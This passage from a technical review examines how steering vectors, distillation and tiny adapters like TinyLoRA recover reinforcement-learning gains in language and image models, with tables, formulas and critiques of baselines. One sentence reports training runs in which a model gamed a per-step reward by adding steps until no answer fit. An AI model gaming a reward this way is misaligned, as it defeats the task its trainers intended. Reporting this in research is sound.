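Cai and colleagues also compared the vectors with the ordinary variation in the base model's hidden states. At each layer, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the states vary most from token to token. They then took the top 10 percent of these directions, which would be 256 of the 2,560 in Qwen3-4B. The share of a vector z that lies in this high-variance subspace is

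e(z) = ‖Pz‖² / ‖z‖²

where P keeps only the part of z inside the subspace. A random vector has an average share of 10 percent. The trained vectors had shares of only 1 to 2 percent on all four science topics, and later orthogonal vectors showed the same pattern.

In a second experiment, the group confined the vectors to the top 30 percent of directions by variance. The vectors' share in the top 10 percent rose to about 15 percent, but the steering no longer recovered the gain. A random vector confined to the same 30 percent would have a share of about 33 percent in the top 10, so the trained vectors still lay less along the highest-variance directions than chance would predict.

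The low share could be a side effect of using constant vectors. In another example from the same paper, the ideal change is (c, 1) for half of the tokens and (−c, 1) for the other half, with the first coordinate in the high-variance subspace. The best constant vector is the average, (0, 1), which has no high-variance part. It captures 1/(1 + c²) of the squared size of the ideal changes, or half if c is 1. In that case, we can't infer anything from the vector's location about the token-dependent changes that a fully trained model might make.

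A separate measurement makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. During ordinary reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues measured how each token's hidden state differed from the base model's and added up the squared sizes of the differences, so that opposite changes could not cancel. While training was stable, the share in high-variance directions stayed well below 10 percent. In runs that later collapsed, this share began to rise before the scores fell. Removing the high-variance part of the gradients kept training stable for 2,000 steps, while removing randomly chosen directions had little effect.

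High-variance directions may carry information about the current token and its context, which adding the same vector at every token could disrupt. That would explain the pattern, but the experiments do not test it directly. A low-variance direction can still be important, since later layers may respond strongly to small changes along it.

The vectors' shared location in the low-variance subspace is only weak evidence that they point the same way. That subspace contains 90 percent of the dimensions, so it has room for thousands of mutually orthogonal vectors.

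### Moving vectors between related models

A steering vector trained on one model can work in another only if both have the same width and depth and their internal coordinates mean roughly the same thing. The second condition is plausible when one model comes from further training of the other. Sinii and colleagues therefore exchanged full sets of vectors, one per layer, among related versions of Qwen2.5 and of Llama-3.1. In the table, 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and 0 means no improvement.

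| Vectors moved from one version to another | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Borrowed vectors helped in 13 of the 14 exchanges, but the median value was only 0.34. The best transfer was from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its Instruct version, whose score rose from 13.4 to 23.2, compared with 23.8 with its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.8 to 34.8. The resulting negative value makes this one-point loss look worse than it is, because the model gains only three points from its own vectors.

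Moving vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B produced the largest absolute gain, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.0 to 30.0. However, the score without vectors varied by almost six points between evaluation runs. The transfer value of 0.74 would fall to about 0.65 if the baseline were six points higher and rise to about 0.79 if it were six points lower.

Vectors also transferred much better from a base model to its Instruct version than in the other direction, by 0.94 to 0.38, 0.55 to 0.36 and 0.74 to 0.28. The angle between two sets of vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. Vectors trained on a base model may have to supply answer formatting and other behaviours as well as any help with the mathematics. An Instruct model already has many of these behaviours, so its vectors would not need to supply them and would be less useful to the base model.

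The Llama results support this explanation. Sinii and colleagues obtained the value of 0.74 by giving the Instruct model the same prompt template as the base model. With that template, the base model's vectors raised the untrained Instruct model's score from 3.3 to 17.0 percent. With the template from the main experiments, the Instruct model scored 11.8 percent without the vectors and 11.7 percent with them.

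Even with the successful transfer, the Instruct model scored below the 21.5 percent it reaches without vectors under the main template and greedy decoding. The transferred vectors may have done little more than help the model handle an unfamiliar prompt and make fewer random errors.

Cai and colleagues studied transfer between subjects instead of models. Starting from one base model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of physics, chemistry, materials science and biology, and then extracted steering vectors from each. They defined the alignment between subjects s and t as

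A(s, t) = average over layers of [cos(v₀ˢ, v₀ᵗ) + cos(v₁ˢ, v₁ᵗ) + cos(v₂ˢ, v₂ᵗ) + cos(v₃ˢ, v₃ᵗ)]

where v₀ to v₃ are the first four orthogonal vectors for each subject. They compared this with how much training on one subject improved the score on another, as a share of the gain from training on the second subject directly. Pairs with higher alignment showed more transfer, and a straight line explained 91 percent of the variation (R² = 0.91).

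This figure comes from only six pairs, all drawn from the same four subjects, so the pairs are not independent. Even if they were, a standard 95 percent interval for R² would run from about 0.4 to 0.99. Similar subjects may also share vocabulary and question types, which could raise both alignment and transfer without any common reasoning skill.

### Whether there is "a reasoning direction"

For a given model, task and layer, training tends to favor certain directions, though weaker substitutes exist. Vectors from most layers have a similar average effect on the output. The layer comparisons rule out a single direction that a researcher could find anywhere in the model, and the differences between science subjects count against one that works for any problem.

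It is also premature to call the shared effect "reasoning", because a vector that helps the model follow a prompt template or avoid random errors could be just as reproducible as one that improves its mathematics. The Llama transfer result depended entirely on the template. Repeating the exchanges with each model's best template, greedy decoding and a lenient grader would show how much of the shared effect remains.

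## Copying an RL-trained model with fixed vectors, and where the copy fails

Vectors trained on reward may raise a model's score in a different way from full fine-tuning, so a more direct test is to fit vectors that imitate a model already trained by reinforcement learning. If the frozen base model with these vectors behaves like the trained one, the effect of the training is close to a constant shift, at least in the output. When reward-trained vectors fall short, the cause may be that training never found the right ones. Imitation is an easier learning problem because the trained model provides a target at every token.

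### Learning from a teacher instead of a reward

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the student is the frozen base model with its trainable vectors. Distillation has two versions, depending on which model writes the practice solutions.

In off-policy distillation the teacher writes them, and the student learns to give the teacher's tokens a high probability:

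loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | context), with y written by the teacher

In on-policy distillation the student writes them, and the teacher scores every token:

loss = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | context) − log π*(yₜ | context)], with y written by the student

Here π is the student's probability and π* is the teacher's. Suppose the student generates a token that it gave a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives the same token 0.1, the difference is log 4, or +1.39, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is −0.69 and the update makes the token more likely.

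Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. It compares on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade each of the novice's own moves.

Neither version uses the correct answers, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its successes. The student can also learn from problems it never solves, which it couldn't do with a 0/1 reward. Distillation therefore tests whether suitable vectors exist, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could have found them.

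### How much of the gain the vectors keep

Cai and colleagues ran this test on five models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions. For each task, they trained a teacher from the student's starting weights using GRPO or its variant DAPO, so the two differed only in what reinforcement learning had changed.

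The vectors were added at layers 5 to 20, one per layer. For Qwen3-4B, this gives 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 trained parameters, about 0.001 percent of the model. Cai and colleagues compared the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, both trained to imitate the same teacher.

On most tasks the vectors recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues plot the result for each task but don't list the exact numbers. The on-policy scores come from the training problems, while the off-policy scores come from separate test problems, where they describe the recovery as comparably high.

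These students already followed chat instructions before the experiment, so learning to box an answer probably explains less of their gain than it does for a base model. Part of the gain could still come from fewer random errors, because each score averages four sampled answers.

### What a constant shift can express

Suppose the teacher differs from the student only in the score it gives the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. At token A, just after a mistake, the student's score for "Wait" should rise by 2 to match the teacher's. The table shows how closely adding the same constant at both tokens can match the teacher's scores, depending on the change required at token B. The last column is the reduction in squared error compared with adding nothing.

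| Needed at A | Needed at B | Best constant | Share of the change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +2 | 100% |
| +2 | +1 | +1.5 | 90% |
| +2 | 0 | +1 | 50% |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, token B might follow a correct final step, where "Wait" would only restart a finished solution. The two corrections cancel, so the best constant correction is zero.

Cai and colleagues derive the general rule for small changes. Let Δ(x) be the change in the hidden state that would best match the teacher at token x, and μ its average over all tokens. If a given change in the hidden state affects the output equally at every token, the best constant vector is μ, and it captures

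share = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + average of ‖Δ(x) − μ‖²)

Lengths here are weighted so that directions with more effect on the output count more. The share falls when Δ(x) varies from token to token. A large difference between teacher and student doesn't lower it by itself, because doubling every Δ(x) leaves the share unchanged. The share measures how well the vector fits the teacher's predictions, not how much of a benchmark gain it recovers.

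The rule applies at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers can still make the vector's effect vary between tokens, but a vector added near the output has few layers after it. A fixed vector should therefore fail first near the output, or when the teacher's corrections vary a lot between tokens.

### Teachers further from the student

Cai and colleagues kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. The vectors copied teachers trained by reinforcement learning well. They did much worse with the other teachers, and some runs collapsed as the gap between teacher and student grew.

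A second comparison used full fine-tuning, LoRA and vectors to train on written solutions, with three sizes of gap between the model and its teacher. When the gap was small, the three methods scored about the same. When it was large, full fine-tuning scored highest, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. One would expect this order if a more distant teacher requires more token-dependent corrections.

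This comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the teacher's distance from the student, so it does not establish that vectors can copy reinforcement learning but not other training. The solutions included a large collection written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The closest teachers also had the advantage of starting from the student's own weights. To separate the two factors, one could train two teachers from the same student, one by reinforcement learning and one on written solutions, and stop both at the same distance from the student.

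*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a similar contrast with another kind of steering, which recovered more of the gap to an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model than of the gap to one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adila and colleagues show that small weight changes are equivalent to activation shifts to a first-order approximation. This approximation can break down when the changes are large, which is a mathematical reason to expect steering to work less well across large gaps.

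### Varying the strength near the output

To study the weakness of late-layer vectors, Cai and colleagues trained one layer at a time and froze the rest. Training all of that layer's weights and using LoRA both worked at every depth they tried, so only the fixed vectors did badly near the output.

The gradients were about as large in the late layers as in the early ones, so a weak training signal does not explain this. Longer training does not help much either. Early vectors learned slowly but approached the middle-layer scores, whereas late vectors stopped improving early on. Gradients from different tokens agreed better near the output, with an average cosine of about 0.14 compared with 0.019 in lower layers. Although better agreement might be expected to favor a shared vector, the average is still low, and it is a poor guide to how strongly each token needs the change.

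Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector depend on the token:

h′ = h + B σ(A h)

In the simplest version, called rank 1, A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. Multiplying A by the hidden state h gives one number, which the function σ turns into a strength between 0 and 1. The model then adds B multiplied by that strength. If σ is the standard logistic function, an Ah of 3 gives a strength of 0.95 and an Ah of −3 gives 0.05. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

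This gate improved the score at all four late layers tested, and brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. But a rank-1 gate has twice as many trained parameters as a fixed vector (5,120 instead of 2,560 in a model as wide as Qwen3-4B), so the improvement could have come from the extra parameters.

Cai and colleagues trained a control with the same number of parameters but a constant in place of the gate σ(Ah), which makes the total shift a constant times B, another fixed vector. The control did not reproduce the improvement, so the extra parameters alone do not explain it. The gate helps because its strength can respond to the hidden state.

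The learned strengths fit this explanation. In the lower and middle layers they were spread across the range from 0 to 1, while near the output they clustered near 0 and 1, so the gate mostly switched the vector on or off. In the logit lens, late vectors point toward words such as "Wait" and "But", which are useful at a few places in a solution and harmful at most others.

In the "Wait" example, a rank-1 gate can add 2 at token A and nothing at token B, which solves the third row of the table. It cannot solve the fourth row, because its strength stays between 0 and 1 and so never reverses the direction. Solving that row takes a second gated direction, or a method such as LoRA whose strengths can be negative. Consistent with this, the score kept rising as Cai and colleagues added more gated directions, and with 16 it came close to the score from fully training the layer.

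Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) had already used the same design, placing a low-rank adapter with a nonlinearity at the output of each layer. Adila and colleagues report that adapting the model there came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 percent of the parameters, about 40 times the share that the fixed vectors take up in Qwen3-4B.

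### Image and video generators

A constant shift seems even less likely to work for image generation, because the words and objects to draw change with every prompt. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested such a shift on eight public models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning.

A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. Many of these models run twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software combines the two predictions.

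Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added vectors to the outputs of its layers. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token but differed between the two runs and between the early and late steps. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), they used 188 vectors containing 288,768 numbers in total, 65 times fewer than the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. Using the same vectors for all steps gave nearly the same result.

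The fitting is a form of off-policy distillation. Meral and colleagues took finished images from the RL-trained model, added noise, and adjusted the vectors s to minimise

average of ‖v(base + s) − v(RL-trained)‖²

where v is the predicted velocity. The reward played no part. They also tried the simpler method of averaging the difference between the two models' activations and adding that average.

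| Model | What the reward measured | Gain recovered, fitted vectors | Gain recovered, averaged difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 90.8% | 61.0% |
| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drift | Human preference (PickScore) | 95.2% | 70.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Correctly written text | 94.4% | 21.5% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and layout | 95.9% | 12.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 90.0% | 64.7% |
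| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 96.3% | 79.0% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, video | Human preference (HPSv3) | 111.9% | 59.3% |
| Wan2.2-5B, video | Visual puzzles checked by rules | 89.8% | 60.8% |

The evidence from video models is weaker. Of the six RL-trained video models the group evaluated, only these two had clearly improved on the relevant reward, and the 95 percent interval for Wan2.2 is 76 to 106 percent.

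The vectors also reproduced most of the RL-trained models' individual successes. On attempts where the base model failed and the RL-trained model succeeded, Meral and colleagues found that the vectors succeeded 91.4 percent of the time for objects and layout and 75.3 percent for written text. When the RL-trained models tried the same prompts again with new noise, they succeeded 93.3 and 71.6 percent of the time. The vectors also reproduced a side effect of reinforcement learning. On PickScore, both reduced the variety of images for a given prompt to 52 percent of the base model's.

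The copy can earn a high reward without making the same predictions as the RL-trained model. The vectors fitted for written text recovered 94 percent of the reward gain but closed only 69 percent of the squared difference in velocity. Those fitted for PickScore closed 88 percent of the difference. Meral and colleagues therefore do not claim that the RL-trained model itself works through these vectors.

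The weak results for the averaged difference support this caution. Reinforcement learning changes many activations, and some of the changes may have little effect on the image. For written text, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the averaged difference produced 96 percent of their gain on its own. The best constant substitute for the training was therefore quite different from the average change that training made to the activations.

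### How one vector can help with different prompts

In SD3.5-M, image tokens and text tokens attend to each other, and the vectors work mainly by changing what the image tokens read from the text. Suppose the vectors shift the key of every text token by the same amount δ. If an image token with query q gives a share m of its attention to the text, the new share m′ satisfies

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · e^(q·δ / √d)

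where d is the size of the attention head. Take two image tokens that each give 20 percent of their attention to the text. If the exponent is +1 for the first, its share rises to 40 percent. If it is −1 for the second, its share falls to 8 percent. The same constant has moved the two tokens in opposite directions, because their queries differ.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by giving the image tokens the text keys and values of the unsteered model. The vectors kept 20.5 percent of their gain on written text and 10.5 percent of their gain on PickScore. The RL-trained models also lost most of their gains in this test, keeping 26.4 and 24.5 percent respectively.

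This mechanism is less useful in language models because their steering vectors shift every token in the same way. If all keys move by the same amount, the change cancels when the attention weights are normalised. This agrees with the 2026 follow-up by Sinii and colleagues, in which the vector from Qwen's next-to-last layer had little effect through the final layer's queries and keys.

### LoRA and random controls

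Meral and colleagues found that a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any of the models they compared, although it should copy the teacher better if the corrections for image generation vary between tokens. On SD3.5-M, the LoRA recovered 90.8 percent of the PickScore gain, the same as the vectors, and 97.0 percent of the gain on written text, compared with 94.4 percent for the vectors. On Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered 69.7 percent of the gain and the vectors recovered 111.9 percent.

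The comparison does not isolate the effect of token dependence, because the LoRA changed the attention outputs while the vectors were added at the layer outputs, and at this size the LoRA had only one or two directions per matrix. A LoRA with 65 times as many parameters came closer to the RL-trained model on PickScore, gaining 1.57 points, compared with 1.47 for the vectors and 1.61 for the RL-trained model. Vectors trained directly on the reward slightly exceeded the gains of the RL-trained models on both PickScore and written text, so the few percent that the copies failed to recover are not a hard limit for constant vectors.

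The fitted vectors raised the PickScore by 1.416 points, whereas random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.704. The gain therefore depends on the vectors' directions.

That control leaves open whether a constant vector could imitate almost any modest change to the weights. Meral and colleagues therefore replaced part of each trained LoRA with random numbers and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors removed 86.5 percent of the error for the PickScore model and 44.0 percent for its random version. For the written-text model, the figures were 68.8 and 32.6 percent. In both cases, the vectors removed about twice as large a share of the error for the changes made by reinforcement learning as for random changes in the same layers. The written-text comparison is less even, because the random version started with about 1.6 times as much error as the trained model.

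Supervised fine-tuning was harder to copy. Meral and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach FLUX.1-dev to draw six invented people from ten images of each. Fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91 percent. The vectors often captured a person's general look but produced a different face.

This matches the weaker results for more distant teachers in language models. But the vectors produced more than two-thirds of the gain in likeness to people the model had never seen. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a constant vector can only amplify what a model already contains.

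## Training as few as 13 parameters, and how small is too small

A set of steering vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model contains about 100,000 trained numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with only 13, which take up 26 bytes. They report 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the 13 numbers to control changes to the weight matrices rather than to add a constant vector, so the effect on the hidden state varies with the input, as it does with LoRA.

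### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

In symbols, LoRA changes a frozen weight matrix W to

W′ = W + BA

At rank 1, B is a single column as long as the layer's output and A is a single row as long as its input. Those lengths set LoRA's minimum size, about 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

An earlier method called LoRA-XS avoids training the long columns and rows by taking them from W itself. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, largest first:

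W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the direction v the input contains, multiplies that amount by σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. LoRA-XS keeps the r largest parts and trains only a small r × r matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

U and V contain the directions of the parts it keeps, and Σ contains their sizes. If r is 1, R is a single number that makes the largest part of W stronger or weaker. For example, an R of 0.1 makes it 10 percent stronger.

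This still requires at least one parameter per matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, four in attention and three in the MLP, so the minimum is 196 parameters.

To get below that, TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices:

R = t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ + … + t_uP_u

The program draws the P's once and never changes them. Training adjusts only the u numbers in t. Morris and colleagues set r to 2, so each P has four entries. If u is 1 and P₁ has the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), a t₁ of 0.1 gives an R with the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.05, 0.1). Training can scale this R or flip its sign, but it cannot change the ratios between its entries.

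Several matrices can also share the same t's. With n layers, m matrices per layer and groups of g matrices that share, the number of trained parameters is

n · m · u / g

With u = 1 and all the matrices in one group, the update is a single number, the smallest size that Morris and colleagues tried. The 13-number update for Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with u = 1 and groups of 16, since 196 matrices divided by 16 is 12.25, which rounds up to 13. The same settings would give 16 numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model (252 / 16, rounded up), which is the smallest size for that model in their main results.

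Further experiments tested how best to allocate a small number of trainable parameters. Raising r from 1 to 2 helped slightly, but higher values made the results worse, possibly because a few numbers cannot control so many fixed directions. It was better to reduce u to 1 before making matrices share parameters. Sharing worked better among matrices at similar depths than among matrices of the same type.

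### The missing baseline

For the main comparison, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 hard problems with GRPO. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best one, averaging over three random seeds. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the recovered gain computed from the six-benchmark average.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six | Recovered gain |
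|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (full) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

Training 13 parameters gains 9.8 points (50.1 − 40.3) out of a possible 14.9, or 66 percent. The 100,352 in the table happens to be the number of parameters in a set of steering vectors for Qwen2.5-7B.

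These percentages have a serious problem because they mix two starting models. Morris and colleagues took the scores for no training and for full fine-tuning from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also used greedy decoding for the untrained model and sampling for the trained one.

The Instruct model starts much higher. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists its scores before this training as 91.6 percent on GSM8K and 75.5 percent on MATH, about the same as after training 13 parameters. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, the same model gained only about three points from a full set of steering vectors.

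The headline result has a similar problem. It comes from a separate experiment in which Morris and colleagues trained and tested only on GSM8K and reported an untrained score of 76 percent. The benefit of the 13 parameters depends heavily on which baseline is right.

| Untrained GSM8K score | Score with 13 numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 76, in the paper's text | 91 | 15 points |
| 88.2, in its results table | 91.8 | 3.6 |
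| 91.6, in Alibaba's report | 91.8 | 0.2 |

The 76 could be a mistake, since the results table gives 76.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model. It could also be a real score from a less favorable prompt or a stricter grader. In another GSM8K test, Morris and colleagues raised the smaller model to 70 percent and reported a gain of more than 10 points. Its untrained score in that test was therefore below 60, so their baselines seem to vary with the set-up. If the 76 is real, part of the 15-point gain may come from answer format.

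Two other models in the paper allow a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct does not appear in Zeng and colleagues' results, so its baselines must have another source. It averaged 32.7 untrained, 37.1 with 16 trained parameters, 45.0 with 252 and 48.0 with full fine-tuning. Training 16 parameters therefore recovered 29 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 252 recovered 80 percent. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores borrowed from Zeng and colleagues appear to be for the right model, and 196 parameters recovered 29 percent of the gain while 392 recovered 70 percent. A few hundred parameters can thus produce most of the gain, but the evidence that about a dozen can do so is weak.

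### Larger models need fewer numbers

Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute number, to reach 95 percent of their best performance. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a handful of parameters might be enough for a trillion-parameter model to learn many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

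Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Qwen gained around 5 points on GSM8K from a single trained parameter, while Llama barely improved with fewer than five and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent. In the 3-billion-parameter versions, training 100 parameters gave Qwen 74 percent and Llama 60 percent. These final scores also reflect how well each model scored before training. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture and pretraining, including exposure to similar problems, as possible reasons. The pattern matches the steering experiment, in which the vectors clearly fell short only on Llama-3.1-8B.

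### Supervised training with the same tiny updates

Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate written solutions, using the same update sizes.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Reinforcement learning scored 8 points higher than supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters and 11 points higher with 120. The doubtful baseline matters less for this comparison, because both methods used the same starting model and the same test.

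Their explanation is about information. Supervised training makes every token of a solution a target, so the update has to capture wording and layout as well as the mathematics. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and the only new information is the reward. If a fraction p of the rollouts is correct, one reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

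A right-or-wrong reward carries 1 bit of information when the probability p of a correct solution is 0.5 and about 0.44 bits when p is 0.91, so the rewards from k rollouts supply at most k bits. The model also writes new solutions in every round, so features of the text unrelated to correctness vary from sample to sample, and their effects on the update tend to cancel.

Thinking Machines had already made a more formal version of this argument. Once the model has written a rollout, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability does not depend on which answers the grader accepts. Information about the grader therefore enters the training update only through the advantage, a single number that can take only a few values.

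By this estimate, their training run on MATH, with about 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts per problem, provides at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million parameters could hold roughly 6 million bits. They therefore expected rank 1 to match full fine-tuning, and it did.

### Does the information argument hold up?

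The argument limits how much a model can learn from the rewards, but it can't be used to predict how few parameters are enough. In the GSM8K experiment, 7,500 problems with four rollouts each over three passes make 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, less than a four-hundredth of that. The bound would have been equally consistent with 13 parameters failing and 5,000 being necessary.

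The argument also separates the two kinds of training less clearly than it first appears. For one problem that the model solves with probability p, a reward r of 0 or 1 gives the average update

E[ r · ∇ log π(y) ] = p · E[ ∇ log π(y) | y is correct ]

The right-hand side is p times the supervised update on the model's own correct answers. Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of this average. So at the start of training, reinforcement learning pushes the model in the same direction on each problem as supervised training on its own correct answers would.

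Morris and colleagues' theoretical comparison assumes that the supervised examples are the model's own outputs. Their experiment used answers from the dataset instead, which they acknowledge may behave differently. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have done worse because someone else wrote the solutions, rather than because every token was a training target. Training 13 parameters on the model's own correct answers, resampled each round, would help settle this.

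An experiment with on-policy distillation gives some evidence for the authorship explanation. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 parameters for Qwen3.5-4B, using either the reward directly or a stronger teacher's score for every token. On mathematics, the teacher's scores led to about 10 percent higher reward after the same number of steps. The small adapter could therefore learn from a dense signal when the model was trained on its own text.

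In a 2026 Stanford course report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested the argument more directly. He reasoned that if adapters need room for the information in the reward, denser rewards should require a higher LoRA rank. He trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a teacher. For each kind of reward, he compared five ranks from 1 to 256 with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds.

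| Reward | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One per answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One per step, at its peak | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5 percent. Rank 1 was enough for all three rewards, and higher ranks did not consistently help. With one reward per step, every run later collapsed because the model learned to add steps until it ran out of space for an answer.

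Gernitis's runs were too short to support the conclusion that the results falsify the capacity argument. Each used 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for this model has around a million parameters, enough to store roughly 2 million bits. Even if the densest reward supplied one bit per token, it would only just have filled the smallest adapter. The test set also had only 100 problems. Repeating the comparison with TinyLoRA adapters of 10 to 10,000 parameters would be a much harder test of the argument.

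### When small updates fail

The main evidence against very small updates comes from *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than a dozen ways of training few parameters. The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Training used about 17,400 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each, and the test was again a set of six benchmarks. The paper's published averages differ from the plain means of the six reported scores, so this section gives both.

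| Method | Published average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| IA³ | 22.3 | 16.4 |

VeRA freezes random low-rank matrices and trains only vectors that rescale them. IA³ multiplies some of the model's internal activations by trained vectors. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum level of "expressivity", and that vector-only methods have less than this minimum.

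Rank-1 LoRA produced no gain in the published averages. This is hard to reconcile with success at 13 parameters, because a rank-1 adapter has far more. Yin and colleagues list it as 0.0015 percent of the model, but that seems too low. Rank 32 is 1.55 percent and a LoRA's size is proportional to its rank, so rank 1 should be about 0.05 percent, or more than 700,000 parameters.

The learning rate is a likely cause. Yin and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for every method in the main comparison, and tried lower rates for ordinary LoRA but no higher ones. Morris and colleagues tried rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on one Llama model. Thinking Machines found that the best rates for LoRA were about ten times those for full fine-tuning. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. With the best rate for each, LoRAs of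 different ranks and full fine-tuning followed almost the same learning curve, and the models learned to backtrack and check their work.

IA³ fell from the untrained model's 40.5 to 22.3 because training moved its multipliers to harmful values. The multipliers start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, so IA³ can always represent the untrained model and a lack of capacity cannot explain the drop. Neither can too low a learning rate, which would have kept the multipliers close to 1.

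The choice of model may also matter, because this one had already learned to reason at length and the easy improvements in format and style were probably gone. Full fine-tuning added only 4.4 points, or 2.2 by the plain mean, so differences between methods are hard to detect. Still, Cai and colleagues recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning in models including this one, using fixed vectors trained to imitate a trained teacher. A small update can apparently capture much of what reinforcement learning adds to such a model, even if training on the reward with these settings does not find that update.

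The results so far do not establish a minimum number of parameters that holds across models. Recovery fell below a third between 63 and 16 parameters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but already between 392 and 196 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama needed more. A badly chosen learning rate can also make an update with hundreds of thousands of parameters look too small.

### Supervised vectors that harm arithmetic

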